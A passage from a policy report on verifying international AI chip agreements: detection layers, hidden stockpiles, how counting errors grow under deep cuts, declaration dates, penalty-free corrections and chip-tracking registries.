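|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it does | Only for chips with good enough features, and others may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
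| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Available early, and useful for hidden sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Available early, and useful for hidden sites |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Available early, and may not need the other state's consent |

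Baker and colleagues intend each complete layer to cover all four kinds of violation. For the existing stock, however, verifiers would have to find hidden chips mainly through the layers that rely on staff and intelligence. A network tap or a power sensor measures only the chips it is attached to, and the owner of a secret site would not install one. Fitting these devices at declared sites would still help, because owners could no longer use the declared chips for unreported work.

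The three layers based on people also need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve many problems, including how to tell whether a tap or sensor is trustworthy. But they are also unsure how well whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

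If each of the three layers had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre, together they would expose it 87.5 per cent of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because a government could use a small staff of trusted officers. That would make both a whistleblower and a revealing interview less likely, and would leave foreign agencies with fewer people to recruit.

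A cheating state would also look for the route where it is least likely to be caught, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing missing chips at declared sites but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret site, the state would choose the secret site, and more checks at declared sites would not change that.

### Confidentiality, small sites and chips in storage

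Companies and armed forces may object to showing foreigners where their chips are. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of chips and owners is less sensitive than information about how the owners use them, because that information could expose valuable AI models. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

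Inspectors making a first count also need to know only a chip's model, identity and location, not what it is computing. They would still have to enter the halls, which would be hardest at military sites. North Korea, for example, cited military secrecy to keep inspectors out of two suspected waste stores. The agreement could let owners cover equipment or choose the inspectors' route, as long as inspectors could reach any chip they selected.

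The objection about small sites is more serious. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents would have the same total computing power as one site of 100,000, and each could pass for an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, because groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a model together. One of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about a six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

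Splitting up a cluster also gives the cheater more ways to be caught, because a hundred sites need more staff, deliveries and network links than one. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of exposure, inspectors would have an 87 per cent chance of learning of at least one. Whether they could then find the rest would depend on the records and people at the site they found.

An agreement could also require owners to move all their AI chips into a limited number of monitored data centres by a certain date, an idea from one of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten discuss. After that date, any group of chips found elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its owner said. Similarly, once the INF treaty's deadline for destroying missiles had passed, any banned missile that inspectors found would have been a violation. But moving the chips would be expensive, and companies would resist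 it.

Chips in storage use no power, give off no heat and do not respond to signals. A hundred thousand H100s, in 12,500 servers of eight, would take up about 1,900 cubic metres before packaging. They would fit in a small warehouse with nothing on its roof to distinguish it from any other. Many legitimate owners also have chips in storage. Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running.

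At declared warehouses, inspectors could open boxes chosen at random, plug in the servers and test them. They could then seal the tested boxes and the rest of the batch, as the IAEA seals nuclear material. On later visits they could check the seals instead of repeating every test. To find undeclared warehouses, they would have only sales records, shipping papers and informants.

A hidden warehouse is less dangerous than a hidden data centre, because chips in boxes do no computing. To use them, the state would need a building with enough power and cooling, which inspectors would have a better chance of noticing. Stored chips also lose value as newer chips improve. If energy efficiency improves 1.6 times a year, chips stored for three years would need about four times as much electricity as new ones for the same work. An agreement that stopped the production of better chips would prevent this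 loss of value, so stricter limits on new chips would make a hidden store of old ones more valuable.

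## How large a gap matters, and how a first chip declaration could be corrected

How many uncounted chips an agreement can tolerate depends on what it requires. If states only have to report their chips, leaving out 5 per cent makes the list 5 per cent short. If they have to destroy most of their chips, the same omission can leave a state with far more than the agreement allows.

### Deeper cuts need a better count

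Suppose a state leaves a fraction u of its chips out of its declaration, and then destroys a fraction c of the chips it declared. The share of its original stock that remains is

(1 − c)(1 − u) + u

The first term is what is left of the declared chips. The second is the hidden chips, which the cut does not touch.

| Cut in declared chips | Should remain | Remains if 5% uncounted | Remains if 1.5% uncounted |
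|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 11.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 1.5% |

If 5 per cent of a state's stock is uncounted, the state has 5 per cent more than it should after a cut of half, but 45 per cent more after a cut of 90 per cent. The last column uses the target in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for joint American and Chinese regulation. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the proposal, the target is to track 98.5 per cent of chips.

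The argument comes from an online forum discussion of a deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a share of their chips once AI reached a certain level of capability. The participant who suggested it thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5 per cent, which would be enough for a minimal version. Another replied that, with an error of that size, a 90 per cent cut would leave the other side with 15 per cent of its chips instead of 10. (The figure is 15 if the agreement sets a fixed ceiling, and 14.5 if it cuts the declared stock by a percentage.) An error of 5 per cent is therefore tolerable if each side destroys half its chips, but not if it destroys nearly all of them.

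The formula also gives the largest acceptable omission. If a state may end up with at most 10 per cent more than the rule allows, the uncounted share must be no more than 10 per cent for a cut of half, 1.1 per cent for a cut of 90 per cent, and 0.1 per cent for a cut of 99 per cent. Public estimates missed Nvidia's announced sales by 7 and 15 per cent for its two main chip generations, so they are far too rough to verify the deeper cuts.

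An estimate that is too high also causes trouble. Suppose a state has 100 chips, but the other side believes it has 105 and insists that it destroy 90 per cent of 105. The state has to destroy 94.5 chips and keeps 5.5 instead of 10. If the estimate were more than about 11 per cent too high, the state would have to destroy more chips than it owned, and its honest declaration would look like cheating.

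The same percentage gap is also larger in absolute terms for a country with more chips. If about 14 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are in the United States and 2 million in China, a 5 per cent gap would be 700,000 for the United States and 100,000 for China. After a 90 per cent cut, China would be allowed 200,000 in total, so Beijing would have good reason to demand a more accurate count of American chips than of its own.

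### What an uncounted stock could do

If the agreement bans large training runs instead of cutting the number of chips, what matters is how many hidden chips it takes to break the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty of this kind. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in 2025. It would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

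The draft gives the time groups of chips would need to reach the first limit, assuming they run at half their peak speed. They would reach the second limit in a tenth of that time.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 16 | 10 weeks | 2 years |

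By this measure a gap of a few hundred chips matters, even though it would be too small to notice in a national total of millions. The draft would therefore require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored site. One forum commenter thought this limit was a bit too low, because existing models trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP had not caused a catastrophe. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would take about a thousand years to do such a run. The objection is fair for current methods, but the limit has to hold for as long as the agreement lasts, and the compute needed for a given result keeps falling.

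Larger gaps are easier to judge against the biggest data centres. On 28 October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put the computing power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 764,000 H100-equivalents. By 6 November it was the third-largest site in the world by power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Five per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about 1.3 times Abilene's computing power. Five per cent of the 53 million projected for the end of 2026 is about three and a half times Abilene's, and Plan A's 1.5 per cent of that total would be slightly more than Abilene's.

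A hidden stock of that size would probably be spread across several sites, which for now makes it less useful for training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered chips reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. They call this assumption pessimistic and adopt it so that their conclusions will still hold if the technology changes. Their assumption is safer for a baseline, since inspectors might not get another chance to look for chips that a state hid at the start.

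Hidden chips could also run models that already exist. The draft mostly permits running existing models, but Scher and his co-authors warn that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, an agreement would have to control running as well as training. Scattered chips would then be much more useful to a cheater, because separate copies of a model can run in separate buildings.

### Does the gap shrink with time?

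If inspectors monitored all new production, hidden chips would make up a smaller share of the stock each year even if nobody found them, which is a reason to worry less about them.

Scher and colleagues reply that risk depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips" and not only on their share of the total. Which of these matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If it is meant to preserve a balance of computing power between two countries, a million hidden chips matter less when each side has 50 million than when each has 10 million. If it is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, a million hidden chips can do the same training however many legal chips there are.

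The absolute number does fall as chips fail, but nobody knows how fast. Epoch AI's range of three to six years for a chip's life is wide, and chips kept in boxes may last longer. Better algorithms work in the other direction. Scher and his co-authors cite research finding that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has fallen to a third each year. If a fifth of a hidden million fail every year, the rest would be equivalent to the following numbers of chips using today's methods:

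| Years after the count | Working chips | Equivalent if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Equivalent if they improve 1.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 800,000 | 2.4 million | 960,000 |
| 2 | 640,000 | 5.8 million | 920,000 |
| 3 | 512,000 | 13.8 million | 880,000 |

If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to keep their training capability constant. A training run that needs 10,000 chips now would need 16 after about six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

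This is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research on AI algorithms as well as count chips. If the restrictions slowed progress to something like the last column, the undeclared chips would slowly lose capability as they wore out. Such restrictions are controversial, as Scher and his co-authors acknowledge, and they would be harder to verify than a chip count. An agreement without them would have to treat an omission in the first declaration as a problem that could grow.

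### Counting on a past or a future date

Scher and his co-authors would have each state submit a register within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, listing the location, model, quantity and, where available, serial number of the chips in every group above the threshold. The argument for a future date is that inspectors can count only what is there when they arrive. The objection is that owners have the whole negotiation, and then four more months, to move chips elsewhere, as the Soviet army did with tanks before the CFE treaty. The draft agreement forbids owners to hide chips or split them into smaller groups, but that rule would bind no one until the agreement took effect. Scher and his co-authors therefore want governments to start tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents before then.

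A past date would remove the reason to rush to move chips. If each state had to declare what it held on the day before talks began, a chip moved during the talks would still count toward its total. No published plan for a chip agreement appears to propose this, and the case for it rests on experience with the CFE treaty.

Inspectors cannot visit the past, so they would have to run the material balance backwards:

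stock on the past date = stock counted now − chips acquired since + chips sold, moved or scrapped since

If inspectors counted 2 million chips, and the state had acquired 600,000, sold 100,000 and scrapped 50,000 since an earlier date, it must have had 1.55 million on that date. If sellers' records showed 1.65 million for the same date, the state would have to explain the other 100,000.

The method depends on good records of every transfer, which smuggled chips do not have. The stock is also growing so quickly that an old figure soon covers only part of it. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are less than two-fifths of the total projected for a year later. A declaration for a past date therefore could not replace a current count, but would be more useful alongside one. A state that had to declare its holdings on both dates, and every transfer between them, would find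 it harder to leave chips out.

### Provisional figures and penalty-free correction

A first declaration of chips will contain honest mistakes. Outsiders make mistakes even when they study a single well-known site. Epoch AI's October figure for Abilene raised its earlier estimate of 509,000 H100-equivalents by half. A government that asked thousands of companies what they owned would get some replies late, and the replies would count some chips twice and define a chip in different ways. It would be sensible to treat its first figures as provisional and let it correct them without penalty for a fixed period.

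The stronger reason is that a state that has deliberately left chips out needs a way to admit it. Suppose a government values its hidden chips at 10 and the penalty for being caught at 100, and expects a 20 per cent chance of discovery. Keeping quiet is worth 10 − (0.2 × 100), or −10. The government does better to confess if an admission brings no penalty, but to keep quiet if an admission brings a penalty of 30. In 2002 Iraq faced a resolution that treated any false statement or omission as contributing to a further breach, and had little to gain from correcting its account.

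Allowing corrections without penalty could encourage a state to hide chips and declare them only if inspectors get close. Assad's government corrected Syria's declaration some 20 times while inspectors kept finding gaps. An agreement could limit this by ending the penalty-free period on a fixed date and excluding any chips that inspectors had already asked about. Inspectors could also withhold some of their evidence until the period ended, so that a state could not be sure what they knew.

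If the agreement sets limits as a percentage of the baseline, a state that added 100,000 chips to its declaration during the free period would raise its own limit, and it could do so with chips bought after the counting date. Inspectors could catch some of these chips by checking serial numbers against the makers' production dates. A simpler rule would make the state declare the extra chips but leave its limit unchanged, though that would slightly punish honest mistakes.

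No plan for a chip agreement appears to include penalty-free correction, just as none appears to include a past counting date. The draft treaty comes closest, with a register that states must update every 90 days. Each update would give states a chance to add missing chips, but the article that creates the register has no rule for a state that admits an earlier omission this way.

### Gathering chips at known sites

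Scher and his co-authors want states to bring nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities as part of compiling the register. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and accept monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move, though their owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. Governments could make the move easier by buying chips outright or subsidising electricity at the new sites.

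The main advantage is that inspectors would have fewer places to watch. An appendix to the draft suggests a staggered schedule by size: clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the remaining ones above 16 within two years. This conflicts with Article V of the draft, which allows 120 days for all of them. On the appendix's schedule, the register would remain incomplete for up to two years even if every state were honest.

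Scher and his co-authors admit that a staged approach gives states more time to hide chips, but they think it would still secure most of the world's chips quickly, because the distribution of known AI clusters suggests that most chips are in relatively few places. The public evidence for this concentration is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributes about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of the world stock at the time, to 13 large American sites. Many other large sites exist, but inspectors would need a far longer list on the first day than outsiders have today.

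Moving chips before anyone has counted them would create new gaps. If 5,000 chips leave a university and 4,800 arrive at the monitored site, inspectors need a count from the university to know that 200 are missing. It is safer to record the chips where they are and then move them under supervision. The draft would allow this, since it requires 14 days' notice of each planned transfer and lets inspectors observe it.

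Some governments would object for military reasons. Scher and his co-authors count it as a benefit that concentrated chips are easier for other countries to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A state that feared an attack would see this as a reason to keep its chips dispersed. It might accept monitoring of its largest data centres, which rivals can already find, and refuse to move its other chips.

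### Keeping sales and scrapping records now

Before any agreement exists, governments could improve a later baseline by requiring companies to record the chips they sell, move and scrap. Several proposals include a version of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes unique identifiers and a registry for the most advanced chips as first steps toward a "Secure Chips Agreement", and would require large computing providers to tell the US government what they own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry where owners report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator. The draft treaty relies on past sales records from chip makers and distributors to check states' declarations.

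In the forum discussion, the participant who thought a 5 per cent estimate was feasible argued that normal records would exist because governments probably wouldn't start hiding chips until late. That is plausible for sales, which companies record for tax and accounting, but much less certain for scrapping. Nobody has a strong reason to keep a broken chip's serial number for years, and someone may already have shredded the chip.

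To stop owners from claiming that hidden chips have failed, the draft treaty treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. This would work for chips that fail after the agreement begins. But suppose a company bought 100,000 H100s, scrapped 3,000 before the agreement and kept no record. Inspectors would count 3,000 fewer chips than the sales ledger shows. If the rule covered old losses, the company would appear to be hiding 3,000 working chips, enough to reach the draft's training limit in about four days. But exempting old losses would let a dishonest company hide 3,000 chips by claiming to have scrapped them before the agreement.

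A useful scrapping record would include the chip's model and serial number, the date, and a receipt from the recycler who destroyed it. Owners could also keep their dead chips until there was an agreement. The chips would take up little space, and inspectors could check the serial numbers directly.

Companies might fear that a central registry would leak their customers' names or reveal to competitors how many chips they had. They could at first keep their ledgers and deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if any entry changes. If inspectors later received the ledger, they could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had altered the file since the deposit.

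A hash cannot show that the ledger was true in the first place, so its value depends on how soon governments ask for it.
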